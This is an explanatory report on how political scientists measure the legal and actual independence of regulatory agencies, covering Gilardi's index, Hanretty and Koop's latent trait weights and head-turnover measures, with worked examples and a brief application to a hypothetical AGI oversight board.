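# Measuring the Legal and Actual Independence of Regulatory Agencies

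## What independence means and why it is measured

Many countries leave the supervision of banks, power grids, telephone networks and medicines to independent regulatory agencies. An independent regulatory agency is a public body with regulatory powers that is not under the command of elected politicians. These agencies write rules, monitor firms and penalise those that break the rules. Political scientists measure how much the law protects an agency from politicians separately from how free it is from them in practice, because an agency can have strong legal protection but little freedom in practice, or the reverse.

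Greece's securities regulator, the Hellenic Capital Market Commission (HCMC), shows how that can happen. Under the current rules, given on HCMC's web page *Board of Directors*, board members serve for five years, are "personally and operationally independent" and answer only to the law and their conscience. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) reports that after the general election of March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board and installed a new chief executive, Alexis Pilavios. His predecessor under the previous governments, Stavros Thomadakis, the husband of a former minister, soon faced prosecution for negligence. The law in 2004 may have differed from today's rules, and of the five changes of government in the period the paper examines, only the one in 2004 brought a new chief executive.

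### The two kinds of independence

Formal (de jure) independence is the protection from politicians that an agency's governing laws provide. Anyone can read those laws to see who appoints the agency's head and for how long, who can dismiss the head, who can overrule a decision, and who controls the money. Actual (de facto) independence is the degree to which an agency makes decisions in practice without political interference or deference to politicians' wishes.

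Under that definition, which follows Hanretty and Koop, an agency can lose its independence in two ways. A politician can interfere with an inducement or a threat, or the agency can take politicians' preferences into account without being asked. A regulator who drops an inquiry because a minister telephoned is not independent, and neither is one who never opens an inquiry because she can guess what the minister would think. Actual independence is hard to observe in large part because an inquiry that was never opened leaves no trace.

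Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, reach much the same conclusion from a more abstract starting point. They define an independent agency as one that forms its own preferences and can act on them without outside constraint. Both abilities are matters of degree, since no organisation is completely isolated from its surroundings.

An agency can be more or less independent in practice than in law. Hanretty and Koop point out that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers that nobody expects them to use often, so an agency there may be freer than its statute suggests. In other countries, politicians habitually ignore provisions they find burdensome.

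American usage is narrower. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Semi-Autonomous Administrative State* that administrative lawyers associate "independence" with the conditions for removing an agency's head. By that test the Food and Drug Administration, which Gilardi and Maggetti list as a prominent independent regulator, is not independent, because the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Coglianese prefers to speak of autonomy, which comes in degrees and every agency needs to some extent. In his view formal independence "may or may not advance autonomy".

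### Independence from whom, and to do what

Like politicians, regulated firms can influence regulators, because they have money, information and jobs to offer. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the agencies meant to police them. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore assess actual independence from politicians and from industry separately. Hanretty and Koop assess only independence from politicians. This makes the measurement cleaner, but a financial regulator that does whatever the banks want can appear fully independent if politicians don't interfere with it.

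The two pressures may even counteract each other. Both works repeat Maggetti's argument that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot of it from industry. By the same reasoning, dependence on industry might shield an agency from ministers. This is a hypothesis with only some evidence behind it, but it is a good reason not to add the two kinds of independence into one figure. Unless stated otherwise, independence here means independence from politicians.

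The breadth of an agency's powers is separate from its independence. An advisory council whose members nobody can dismiss is very independent but can do almost nothing, while an inspectorate that can close a factory overnight is powerful but not independent if the minister can dismiss its head at will. The literature does not distinguish the two consistently. Gilardi's widely used scoring scheme counts an agency's powers to make rules, monitor firms and impose sanctions towards its formal independence. Hanretty and Koop treat powers as a different feature, which is the better approach. If a score rises when an agency gains new powers, a high score no longer indicates how well the agency could resist a minister.

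### Why a government would tie its own hands

It seems odd that politicians create agencies they cannot command. The standard explanation is credible commitment, meaning that giving up control makes a government's promises more believable. Doing so addresses a problem economists call time inconsistency, in which the best policy for a government to promise is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on the promise.

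Suppose a government wants to open its electricity market to private companies after decades of state monopoly. An investor could build a power station for €500 million that would produce a million megawatt-hours a year for 20 years. Leaving interest aside, the investor must recover €25 of building costs on each megawatt-hour, and fuel and staff cost another €30. The investor therefore breaks even at €55 per megawatt-hour, which is the price the government promises.

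Once the station is built, the investor cannot take it away and will keep running it at any price above €30, since some return on the €500 million is better than none. A minister facing an election can therefore cut the price to €35 and save customers €20 million a year without interrupting the electricity supply. The investor then gets back €100 million of the €500 million.

The investor can work all this out before spending anything, so the minister's promise is worth little even if the minister is sincere, because a successor may not be. The investor may stay away or ask for compensation for the risk. With a one-in-four chance of a cut to €35 from the outset, the promised price has to be about €62 for the investor to break even on average. If the chance falls to one in ten, about €57 is enough. A more believable promise would be worth the €5 difference in price to customers.

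Handing the price to an independent agency is meant to reduce that chance. The agency's head does not stand for election, and the minister who does can neither set the price nor remove the person who sets it. Gilardi and Maggetti say the argument applies especially to utilities, because governments had to persuade private investors to enter markets that had belonged to a state-owned company. They add that a government that expects to lose office may also want an independent agency because it makes it harder for successors to undo its policy.

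The investor cares only about whether the next minister will respect the statute, so a law that everyone expects the next government to ignore does not change the one-in-four estimate. The commitment is also never absolute, because any parliament that can create an agency can abolish it. Its strength depends on how much political damage a government would suffer by breaking it.

There is evidence that governments reason somewhat like this. Gilardi scored the statutes of Western European regulators and found that utility regulators have significantly more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines or the environment, where governments have less need to attract investors. Formal independence was also higher in countries where governments with different views often replace each other, and in countries with few veto players, meaning actors whose agreement is needed to change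 a policy or law. The last result fits the theory, because policy is already hard to reverse where many actors must agree, so an independent agency adds less.

Independent regulators have also spread through food safety and the environment, which the credibility theory does not easily explain. Gilardi and Maggetti accept this and narrow the claim. They argue that governments set up independent regulators largely because other countries and sectors already had them, until the independent agency became the default and alternatives had to be justified. They use credibility to explain how much independence a government then grants. This is a reasonable revision, though it means accepting that many agencies were created because they were in fashion.

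A second motive is shifting blame. Hanretty and Koop note that a minister who hands a decision to an agency can also hand over responsibility if the decision turns out to be unpopular. When electricity prices rise, for example, the minister can blame the regulator. Like credibility, this gives politicians some reason not to interfere, since a minister who visibly interferes will be blamed again. But an investor with €500 million at stake will look closely at whether the agency really decides for itself, while the appearance of independence may be enough for a government that only wants to avoid blame. Such a government could be content with a law that makes the agency independent, while occasionally influencing its decisions in private.

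### From statute to outcomes

The usual argument for independent regulators is that independence produces better policy. Hanretty and Koop set out three steps this requires, any of which can fail. Provisions in a statute must lead to independent conduct, that conduct must lead to different decisions from those politicians would have made, and those decisions must lead to better outcomes, such as cheaper power or safer banks.

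Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent both in law and in fact, with more than 2,500 staff and important powers. Critics nonetheless blamed it for a "light-touch" approach and for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008, and the government planned to split it up. How far independence improves a regulator's performance is "a largely unanswered question", they write, partly because regulators have so many vague and competing goals that nobody agrees on what good performance would be.

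Comparing formal with actual independence tests only whether the independence written into an agency's statute shows up in its conduct. This question is narrower than whether independent regulators are a good idea, and easier to study, because statutes and conduct can both be measured in some way. Researchers score statutes with a formal independence index. For conduct, they mostly use indirect signs, such as how quickly agency heads leave and whether they leave after a change of government.

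The link between formal and actual independence is also worth testing because people readily assume it. Hanretty and Koop wrote in 2012 that nobody had convincingly shown that agencies with more formal independence have more actual independence, and the studies they reviewed pointed in different directions. Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies, for instance, traced their autonomy to the reputations and networks they built. If actual independence depends mostly on reputation, perfecting the dismissal clause in a statute will do little to increase it. Still, the statute is the part that politicians control when they set up a regulator, since they cannot legislate its reputation.

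### For-cause removal, fixed terms and self-funding

Statutes protect agencies by many devices. Three of them come up constantly, and each has a well-known way round it.

For-cause removal protection allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, not for disagreeing with the government. Without it, the official serves at will, and a minister or president can dismiss her for any reason or none. The protection covers only dismissal, so it does not prevent others from making an official's job unpleasant. Hanretty and Koop found few clear-cut dismissals among European agency heads, most of whom "jump before they are pushed".

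The fixed terms that European statutes set for agency heads range from under four years to more than six. Most legislatures sit for about four years, so a head with a six-year term will normally still be in office after the next election. The removal rule determines whether a minister can dismiss the head before the term ends. Governments usually get round these protections through renewal. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, and a government that wants a change can wait for the term to end. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he had quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive measures against former state-owned utilities. Such refusals are legal, and they were by far the most common political replacement that Hanretty and Koop found. Indices of formal independence therefore give non-renewable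 terms a higher score.

A self-funding agency lives on fees from the firms it regulates rather than grants from the state budget, so politicians cannot quietly punish it by cutting its grant. But the agency may not be free to spend the fees it collects, because it may still need a ministry to approve its budget. Fees also give the agency a stake in the prosperity of the firms that pay them, so self-funding may make it more independent of politicians but less independent of industry.

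### Why the question arises for an AGI board

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across most intellectual work. An AGI board would be a statutory body that oversees or decides on the development and use of such systems. Its designers would face the power station problem in a sharper form. Suppose the board can forbid the release of a system it considers dangerous. The government of the day may want the system released, for growth or an advantage over a rival state, or may want to use it itself. The board's refusal is effective only if its members can refuse and keep their seats. Developers are in a similar position to the investor. A company that accepts costly safety rules on the understanding that its competitors must do the same needs to believe that the rules will outlast the next election.

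A new board would have no record of departures or budget cuts by which to judge its independence. Its designers would have a draft statute, and could use the experience of other agencies to estimate how much independence such a statute provides in practice.

The United States had no such board at the start of December 2026. It had the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October. According to his announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), four serving officials, including the director of national intelligence, lead the group, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing the technology. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the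 shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

Of the current proposals, the closest to an independent board is in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours a commission of perhaps five members, independent in principle, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional authority to create one after recent Supreme Court rulings. As a fallback, he suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Courts would not enforce this promise, so members would have almost no formal protection against dismissal, and the commission would stay independent only as long as presidents kept the promise.

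## Scoring the legal protection in a statute

A formal independence index turns a statute into a number, usually between 0 and 1. An assessor answers the same list of questions about every agency's law, gives each answer a code and averages the codes. The scores make it easy to compare a Swedish medicines regulator with a Spanish electricity regulator, but they depend on many small decisions about which questions to ask and how much weight to give each answer.

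The method comes from the study of central banks. In 1992 the economists Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored central bank laws on sixteen items, including four on the bank's governor and eight on limits on its lending. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied the method to regulators, using an index he first published in 2002. He kept many of the items on governors, dropped those that make sense only for a bank, and added questions on matters such as staffing and reappointment. Most of his critics also start from his questions.

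### The questions and their codes

Gilardi divides the index into five parts, each worth a fifth of the total: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. The table lists his questions and codes, and its last column applies them to an invented electricity regulator.

| Part | Question | Codes | Invented regulator |
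|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Length of term | Over 8 years 1; 6 to 8 years 0.8; 5 years 0.6; 4 years 0.4; under 4 years or at the appointer's discretion 0.2; no fixed term 0 | 6 years: 0.8 |
| Head | Who appoints | The board 1; parliament and government in some mixture 0.75; parliament 0.5; the government as a whole 0.25; one or two ministers 0 | The government: 0.25 |
| Head | Dismissal | Impossible 1; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67; no rule 0.33; at the appointer's discretion 0 | Unrelated to policy only: 0.67 |
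| Head | Other government posts | Forbidden 1; with the government's permission 0.5; allowed, or no rule, 0 | Forbidden: 1 |
| Head | Reappointment | Never 1; once 0.5; more than once 0 | Never: 1 |
| Head | Independence a condition of appointment | Yes 1; no 0 | Yes: 1 |
| Board | The same six questions, with appointment by the agency's head earning 1 | As above | Same answers |
| Government and parliament | Law declares the agency independent | Yes 1; no 0 | Yes: 1 |
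| Government and parliament | Duties to the government | None 1; annual report for information 0.67; annual report needing approval 0.33; full accountability 0 | Report needing approval: 0.33 |
| Government and parliament | Duties to parliament | As for the government | Report needing approval: 0.33 |
| Government and parliament | Who, apart from a court, can overturn decisions | Nobody 1; a specialised body 0.67; the government, with conditions, 0.33; the government freely 0 | Government, with conditions: 0.33 |
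| Finance and organisation | Source of the budget | Industry fees 1; fees and government money 0.5; government money 0 | Both: 0.5 |
| Finance and organisation | Control of the budget | The agency 1; an audit office or court 0.67; agency and government 0.33; government 0 | Agency and government: 0.33 |
| Finance and organisation | Internal organisation | The agency decides 1; agency and government 0.5; government 0 | Government: 0 |
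| Finance and organisation | Staffing | As for internal organisation | Agency and government: 0.5 |
| Powers | Who regulates | The agency alone 1; with another independent authority 0.75; with parliament 0.5; with the government 0.25; the agency only advises 0 | Between 1 and 0.75: 0.9 |

The six codes for the head average 0.79, which rounds to 0.8, and the board has the same answers and so the same score. Relations with government and parliament average 0.5, and finance and organisation average 0.3. Powers are harder to score because Gilardi has a single question for all of them. The invented regulator sets prices alone, which would score 1, but polices market abuse jointly with the competition authority, which would score 0.75. An assessor might choose a score in between, such as 0.9. The five part scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.66.

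The index gives each of its five parts equal weight, so a question counts for more when its part has fewer questions. The part on the agency head has six questions, each worth a thirtieth of the index. Each question on finance is worth a twentieth. The single question on powers is worth a fifth, six times as much as the question on whether a minister can dismiss the head.

Suppose a new government amends the law so that ministers can dismiss the head and the board members at will. The total score falls only from 0.66 to 0.62, although the agency would no longer be independent by the American test, which looks at the conditions for removal. On Gilardi's codes, the six-year term still scores 0.8 and the ban on reappointment still scores 1, even though a minister can now end any term at any time. Averaging counts each provision separately, so the total barely reflects that the dismissal clause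 has undone several others.

### Scores across Western Europe

Gilardi scored 106 regulators in Norway, Switzerland and the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union before its 2004 enlargement. The regulators cover telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. He sent questionnaires to agency officials instead of reading the statutes himself, because he could not always find the documents or read the language. He asked only about formal procedures laid down in law.

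The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. Twenty-three of the 106 scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating instead of a separate agency. Without them the average is about 0.52, so the invented regulator, at 0.66, has more legal protection than a typical Western European agency had.

Utility regulators (telecommunications and electricity) scored about twice as high as regulators of medicines, food and the environment, which Gilardi calls social regulators. Regulators in Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden scored much higher on average than those in Germany and Switzerland. After Gilardi controlled for how often governments alternate in each country and how many veto players it has, utility regulators still scored 0.32 higher than social regulators, and financial-market and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher.

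The zeros account for a good part of these gaps. Gilardi also ran a model that first estimates whether a country has a separate agency in a sector and then how independent that agency is. In the second step, utilities regulators scored 0.13 higher than social regulators, while financial-market and competition regulators did not differ significantly from social ones. He distrusts this model because nearly the same variables have to explain both steps, and he relies more on the pattern shared by his three models. Still, the sector averages clearly reflect both whether an agency exists and how independent it is. Governments are more likely to leave food safety or the environment to a ministry, and they may also give the agencies they do create in those sectors somewhat less protection.

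There are exceptions. Sweden's pharmaceuticals regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44. If governments granted independence only to reassure investors, the electricity regulator should have scored higher. Gilardi accepts that credibility cannot explain this case, and mentions that governments may also make social regulators independent to shift blame.

### Why powers are not independence

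If the legislature takes away all the invented regulator's powers and leaves it only to advise, its score falls from 0.66 to 0.48, even though its head, board and budget stay the same and ministers have no new way to put pressure on it. If the legislature instead gives it sole charge of everything, including market abuse, the score rises to 0.68. The four parts of the score other than powers average 0.60 in all three cases. The difference between 0.48 and 0.68 is almost as wide as the gap Gilardi found between financial-market and competition regulators and social regulators, and it has nothing to do with protection from politicians.

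In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop's first objection to existing indices is that they confuse an agency's independence with its powers. The confusion matters most when a researcher uses the score to explain something else. Robert Elgie's index of central banks, for example, counts a bank with many instruments of monetary policy as more independent. If banks that score well on such an index also have lower inflation, the researcher cannot tell whether the banks resisted politicians or had better tools. She also cannot ask whether legislators give more or less independence to agencies with wide powers, because the score already includes those powers.

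Other indices go further than Gilardi's in counting an agency's powers as independence. Edwards and Waverman, who scored telecommunications regulators, include power over interconnection disputes, which are about the terms on which one telephone company connects its network to another's. In an index by Elgie and McMenamin, powers make up half the score, so an agency with full powers would get 0.5 even if its head and board had no protection. Wonka and Rittberger, who adapted Gilardi's index to European Union agencies in 2009, treat an agency that can take binding decisions as more independent than one that cannot. An EU agency that only gives scientific advice therefore loses marks even if no politician influences the advice.

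Gilardi's question is relevant to independence because a regulator that shares price-setting with a ministry has to reach agreement with it, which gives the minister a way to influence the price. But his codes don't distinguish this from a regulator that has narrower responsibilities. An assessor who wants to capture the minister's influence would do better to ask whether the agency needs the government's consent, and to record the breadth of its powers separately.

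### Order, distance and weight

Gilardi's scores also depend on rankings that he does not test. He gives appointment by parliament 0.5 and appointment by the government 0.25, reasoning that protection grows with distance from the executive. Hanretty and Koop doubt that this ranking holds for independence from politicians in general. A cabinet with a parliamentary majority can usually get the appointments it wants under either rule. Where each party in parliament can fill some of the seats, each may choose a loyalist, and the board could be more partisan than one appointed by a minister alone.

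The distances between the codes raise a similar problem. A ban on reappointment scores 1, a single reappointment 0.5 and unlimited reappointment 0, so allowing one reappointment lowers the score as much as then removing the limit. Hanretty and Koop argue that allowing the first reappointment does most of the harm. After two terms a head may want to retire or move on, so the chance of a third gives the minister little hold over her. The codes only rank the rules, but averaging them treats the distances between ranks as known.

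Cukierman and his colleagues chose the weights that seemed "most plausible" to them. Gilardi weighted his five parts equally because nobody knew their true importance. That is defensible, but the way he groups the questions still determines how much each one counts. Moving an agency's funding from government grants to industry fees adds 0.05 to its score. Allowing its head to be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, rather than at will, adds 0.02. It seems unlikely that anyone ranking the two changes directly would count the first more than twice as much as the second.

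In *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, the economist Paloyo (2026) shows that indices in general have this problem. He proves that no index that adds up weighted components can guarantee correct estimates of all the effects in a regression with several variables, even with unlimited data. Using simulations and data on the 2024 United States election, he finds that researchers' conclusions often depend on which index they chose. He advises defending the choice of a measure as carefully as any other part of an analysis, which few people do when they use an independence score as one variable among others.

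### Estimating the weights from the statutes

Hanretty and Koop tried to replace assumed weights with estimated ones. They listed 502 organisations worldwide, using the membership lists of international bodies in Gilardi's seven sectors, then surveyed them online and obtained data on 175 agencies. Their questions were mostly Gilardi's, but they asked separately whether the law had any rule on a point. They described the survey as being about agency governance and never mentioned independence, to discourage flattering answers.

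Their method, a latent trait model, is best known from educational testing. Suppose a teacher has a class's answers to a long exam and knows nothing else about the students. Those who do well on most of the exam are probably the strong students, so the teacher can evaluate each question by checking who got it right. If the strong students mostly did and the weak ones mostly did not, the question is a good guide to ability and deserves a lot of weight. If both groups did equally well, the question doesn't help measure ability. If the weak students did better, the answer key may be wrong.

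Hanretty and Koop treat agencies as students, legal provisions as test questions and formal independence as the ability being tested. A provision with several possible answers, such as the length of a term, is like a question with part marks. The model estimates how much harder each further mark is to get, so a move from five years to six can count for more or less than a move from four to five. For each provision, an agency's tendency towards a more protective answer equals a constant, plus the agency's independence multiplied by the provision's weight, plus random noise. The model estimates the constants, the weights and each agency's independence together.

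Four of Gilardi's questions turned out to be useless for this purpose, with weights close to zero or negative, and Hanretty and Koop dropped them:

- whether the agency alone has the power to regulate its sector
- what duties it has to report to parliament
- who appoints its head
- who appoints its board members.

Agencies with heavier reporting duties to parliament tended to have more protection elsewhere in their statutes, the opposite of what Gilardi assumed in his coding. Perhaps parliaments ask for reports in return for granting independence, though the data cannot show this. The same reversal appeared for appointment by the executive, which is the most surprising result because every index Hanretty and Koop knew of had a question on appointments.

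The remaining weights, from Hanretty and Koop's later article on Western Europe, vary a great deal, and the table gives a selection. The last column converts each weight into a probability. It takes an agency with an even chance of clearing a given step, such as a ban on other posts, and shows its chance after it moves up one unit on the model's independence scale. The calculation assumes random noise with a standard deviation of one, as is usual in such models.

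| Provision | Weight | Chance after moving up one unit, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the head may hold other public posts | 1.52 | 94% |
| Whether board members can serve again | 1.35 | 91% |
| Whether independence is a condition for joining the board | 1.17 | 88% |
| Whether the head can serve again | 1.06 | 86% |
| Length of board members' terms | 1.00 | 84% |
| Grounds for dismissing the head | 0.58 | 72% |
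| Length of the head's term | 0.55 | 71% |
| Who decides the internal organisation | 0.48 | 68% |
| Who controls the budget | 0.16 | 56% |
| Source of funding | 0.13 | 55% |
| Who decides on staffing | 0.13 | 55% |

Restrictions on holding other posts distinguish well-protected agencies from poorly protected ones quite reliably, while the source of funding and control over staffing barely distinguish them. Compared with Gilardi's index, the model gives much more weight to provisions on the agency's head and board, and much less to those on how the agency runs itself.

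The model also ranks concessions by how reluctant politicians seem to be to make them. Giving control of the budget to an audit office instead of the government or parliament is an easy concession. Hanretty and Koop suggest this may be because audit offices themselves act for politicians. Limiting reappointment is also easy, and it matters more. The hardest concessions are giving the agency complete control over its internal organisation and giving its head a term of more than six years. Hanretty and Koop recommend that a researcher with time for only one question ask about the length of board members' terms, which has a large weight and enough possible answers to separate agencies at many levels of independence.

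### What a weight of 0.13 means

A high weight means that a provision tends to appear in the same statutes as other protective provisions, not that it does much to protect the agency. If drafters in many countries copied the same model law, its clauses would occur together and receive high weights, even those that made no difference in practice. A powerful safeguard that legislators adopted for unrelated reasons would receive a low weight.

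Funding may well be such a safeguard. The weight of 0.13 means that agencies funded by fees are hardly more likely than others to have long terms or strict rules on holding other posts. The survey has no evidence on whether fees protect an agency in a year when the finance minister wants to punish it. Hanretty and Koop concede in a note that theory might justify keeping a question whatever its weight, but they argue that nobody's prior knowledge of independence is strong enough to override the data. That is a fair argument for ranking 175 agencies on a single scale, but a less convincing one for finding the weak point in one statute, such as a draft law on an AGI board. An assessor of a single statute should look at the funding clauses on their own.

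The same caution applies to appointments. Hanretty and Koop suggest that the method of appointment may affect actual independence even though it is unrelated to formal independence. So it makes sense to leave appointments out of the score but still record who makes them.

The model also does not account for one clause undoing another. It treats each provision as separate evidence of the agency's place on the scale, so a long term for the head counts in the agency's favour even when ministers can dismiss the head at will.

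### Whether the choice of index changes the findings

Hanretty and Koop ran Gilardi's raw data through their model and repeated his regression with the new scores. The differences between sectors changed little. The advantage of utility regulators over social regulators fell from 0.32 to 0.29, and that of financial-market and competition regulators rose from 0.22 to 0.23. Countries with more veto players still gave their regulators less formal independence.

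Gilardi found that formal independence rises with the risk that a rival coalition will replace the government, up to a point, and then falls. He reasoned that a government that expects to lose office and return soon afterwards would constrain itself about as much as its opponents. With the new scores the fall disappears, and independence keeps rising with the risk of replacement, which fits Paloyo's warning. Utility regulators have more legal protection than others under either index, but the claim about governments that alternate quickly depends on the scoring, so anyone who repeats it should name the index used.

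The new scores also match the conduct of sixteen Western European agencies slightly better than Gilardi's do, though with so few agencies neither match is statistically significant. Gilardi's simple average is therefore good enough for a broad comparison across sectors, and anyone can calculate it by hand. Leaving out the powers question improves it further. The latent trait model is worth the extra work when the score will go into a regression, where measurement errors distort the results.

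### Choices left to the assessor

Whichever index they use, assessors have to decide how to score gaps in the law. Statutes often have no rule on dismissal, reappointment or the length of a term. Cukierman and his colleagues treated a missing rule on dismissal as if the law forbade dismissal. Gilardi gives it 0.33, one step above dismissal at will. He also gives a law with no rule on whether the agency head may hold another government post the same 0 as a law that expressly allows it. Hanretty and Koop object that legislators who want a strong agency may leave out a ban because they assume nobody in government would accept such a post, and would have included one if anyone had raised the point.

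The way an assessor treats missing rules can have a large effect on a score. Suppose the invented regulator's law has no rule on whether the head or board members may hold other posts. If the assessor scores both questions 0, the regulator's score falls from 0.66 to 0.59, a bigger drop than when ministers gained the power to dismiss everyone at will. If the assessor leaves the two questions out and averages the rest, the score is 0.64.

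Hanretty and Koop asked separately whether a rule existed, so they could test what its absence means. A missing rule indicates weak protection when it concerns the length of a term or the other posts an agency head may hold, but not when it concerns dismissal or the other posts board members may hold. An agency with no rule on dismissal can be more independent overall than one whose law has an explicit but weak rule. Hanretty and Koop recommend treating a missing rule as missing data rather than lowering the agency's score. An assessor could also calculate the score both ways and report the range.

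Some agencies have a single head and no board. Hanretty and Koop recorded the board questions as not applicable in such cases, which their model can handle. An assessor using a simple average must either drop the board score and divide by four, which would give the invented regulator about 0.63, or count the head's score twice. Neither choice is obviously right, because a lone head may be easier to pressure than a board of seven, and the index doesn't measure this. An assessor comparing countries must also decide whether to score a ministry that regulates directly as 0, as in Gilardi's data, or leave it out. Much of the gap between sectors depends on this decision.

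The score may also depend on who reads the law. Officials know their own statutes, but they may describe how things are usually done instead of what the law provides. Researchers can stick to the text but may misunderstand it, especially in a foreign legal system. Hanretty and Koop read the statutes of the 20 European competition authorities that had answered their survey and compared 616 answers. Agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute part of the disagreement to their own caution. Where a statute provided for nominations, they often could not tell whether these were binding and recorded that there was no specific rule, while the officials usually gave a definite answer. The officials may have known the law better, or they may have been reporting a custom, which an index of formal independence should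 leave out.

Agencies in richer countries were more likely to respond, so Hanretty and Koop warn that their weights may not hold for developing countries. Response rates did not differ significantly by type of legal system.

Because statutes change, an assessor comparing law with conduct must score the law that was in force when the conduct occurred. For their Western European study, Hanretty and Koop scored Gilardi's data on the statutes with their own model. They compared these scores with the departures of agency heads over the whole life of each agency, although many of the statutes had changed during the 1990s. They acknowledge that if legal protection has generally grown stronger, slightly outdated data could make it look less effective than it is. When they repeated the analysis for 1990 to 2010 only, the results were similar.

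That is reassuring about the average of 87 agencies, but it is little help with a particular one. A single score for Greece's securities regulator, based on today's rules, might not describe the law under which the government replaced its whole board in 2004. For a single agency, it is better to score and date each version of the statute. The invented regulator would then score 0.66 until the amendment on dismissal and 0.62 afterwards. The record should also keep the individual answers, since the drop of 0.04 does not show that ministers can now dismiss everyone in charge.

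## Counting the departures of agency heads

A dismissal clause sets out what ministers may do to a regulator, while the dates when agency heads leave are partial evidence of what ministers actually do. These dates are usually public, because agencies announce a new head and newspapers report it, so an assessor can collect them without asking for anyone's opinion.

Researchers calculate a few measures from the dates. The turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of an agency's heads. Political vulnerability (VUL) is the share of government changes followed within six months by a change of agency head. In a 2007 study of Western European regulators, Maggetti used the share of heads who left before two-thirds of their legal term had passed. A higher value on any of these measures suggests less independence.

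### Borrowed from central banks

Economists devised TOR and VUL to study whether independent central banks keep inflation lower. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti's *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992) used indicators of actual independence alongside a legal index for 72 countries. These included the rate at which governors changed and a questionnaire that specialists answered in 23 countries. Cukierman and Webb's *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995) extended this work. Hanretty and Koop took both measures from these two articles.

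TOR has a mixed record in its original field. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) collected turnover rates for a very large sample of countries. After controlling for other influences on inflation, it often found no significant link with turnover. Where it did find one, the link became significant only when high-inflation countries were added. Those countries can't show whether turnover causes inflation, since a government may sack its central bank governor because prices are out of control.

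Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years* gives figures for 28 central banks in 2022. Most had three, four or five governors in two decades, a handful had two, and the highest number was above ten. Most of these banks therefore had a TOR of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, a range so narrow that one early retirement noticeably changes a bank's rank. The trade publication concludes that turnover probably does not reflect independence. That seems right for the banks in the middle, though ten governors in 20 years would still justify a closer look.

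### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has a statute that gives its head a six-year term. The agency has had six heads in 24 years, and the country has changed government five times, in years 4, 8, 13.7, 17 and 20.8.

| Head | In office | Years served | Last change of government before leaving | Gap | Counts towards VUL | Left before two-thirds of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Years 0 to 6 | 6 | Year 4 | 24 months | No | No |
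| B | Years 6 to 12 | 6 | Year 8 | 48 months | No | No |
| C | Years 12 to 14 | 2 | Year 13.7 | 4 months | Yes | Yes |
| D | Years 14 to 19 | 5 | Year 17 | 24 months | No | No |
| E | Years 19 to 21 | 2 | Year 20.8 | 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| F | Years 21 to 24 | 3 | Year 20.8 | 38 months | No | Yes |

The average tenure is four years, so TOR is 0.25. A head left within six months after two of the five changes of government, so VUL is 0.40. C, E and F left before serving four years, which is two-thirds of a six-year term, so Maggetti's share is 3 of 6, or 0.5. D also left before her term ended, but she had served five years, so she isn't counted.

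TOR does not account for the legal term. An agency with four-year terms also has a TOR of 0.25 when every head serves the full term. Maggetti's share corrects for this, but it cannot be calculated for an agency whose heads have no fixed term.

Hanretty and Koop combine TOR and VUL into one score. They put each on a common scale by subtracting the sample's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the agencies differ. They then average the two results and subtract the average from one, so that a higher score means more independence. In their sample TOR has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while VUL has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.14. For the invented agency the steps are:

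- TOR: (0.25 − 0.19) ÷ 0.12 = 0.50
- VUL: (0.40 − 0.09) ÷ 0.14 = 2.21
- average of the two: 1.36
- score: 1 − 1.36 = −0.36

Scores in the sample range from −2.03 to 1.88, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The invented agency's score is about one and two-thirds standard deviations below the mean.

Most of that shortfall comes from VUL, which depends on two departures. If C had stayed three months longer, she would have left more than six months after the change of government. VUL would fall to 0.20 and the score would rise to 0.36. If E had also stayed past the six-month mark, VUL would be zero and the score would be 1.07, slightly above average. The agency would still have had six heads in 24 years and a TOR of 0.25.

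### Collecting the dates

Hanretty and Koop gathered the dates for 321 heads of 87 agencies from press releases and newspaper archives, in most cases going back to the agency's foundation. This is a large data set for the subject, but it averages fewer than four heads per agency, so each agency's score depends on a few departures.

Where they could not find the day of an appointment, they used the first of the month, and where they could not find the month, they used January. This hardly affects TOR, but it can decide whether a departure counts towards VUL. If a government takes office in October and a new head arrives in an unknown month of the following year, the January date puts the change within the six months that count towards VUL, even if it happened in September.

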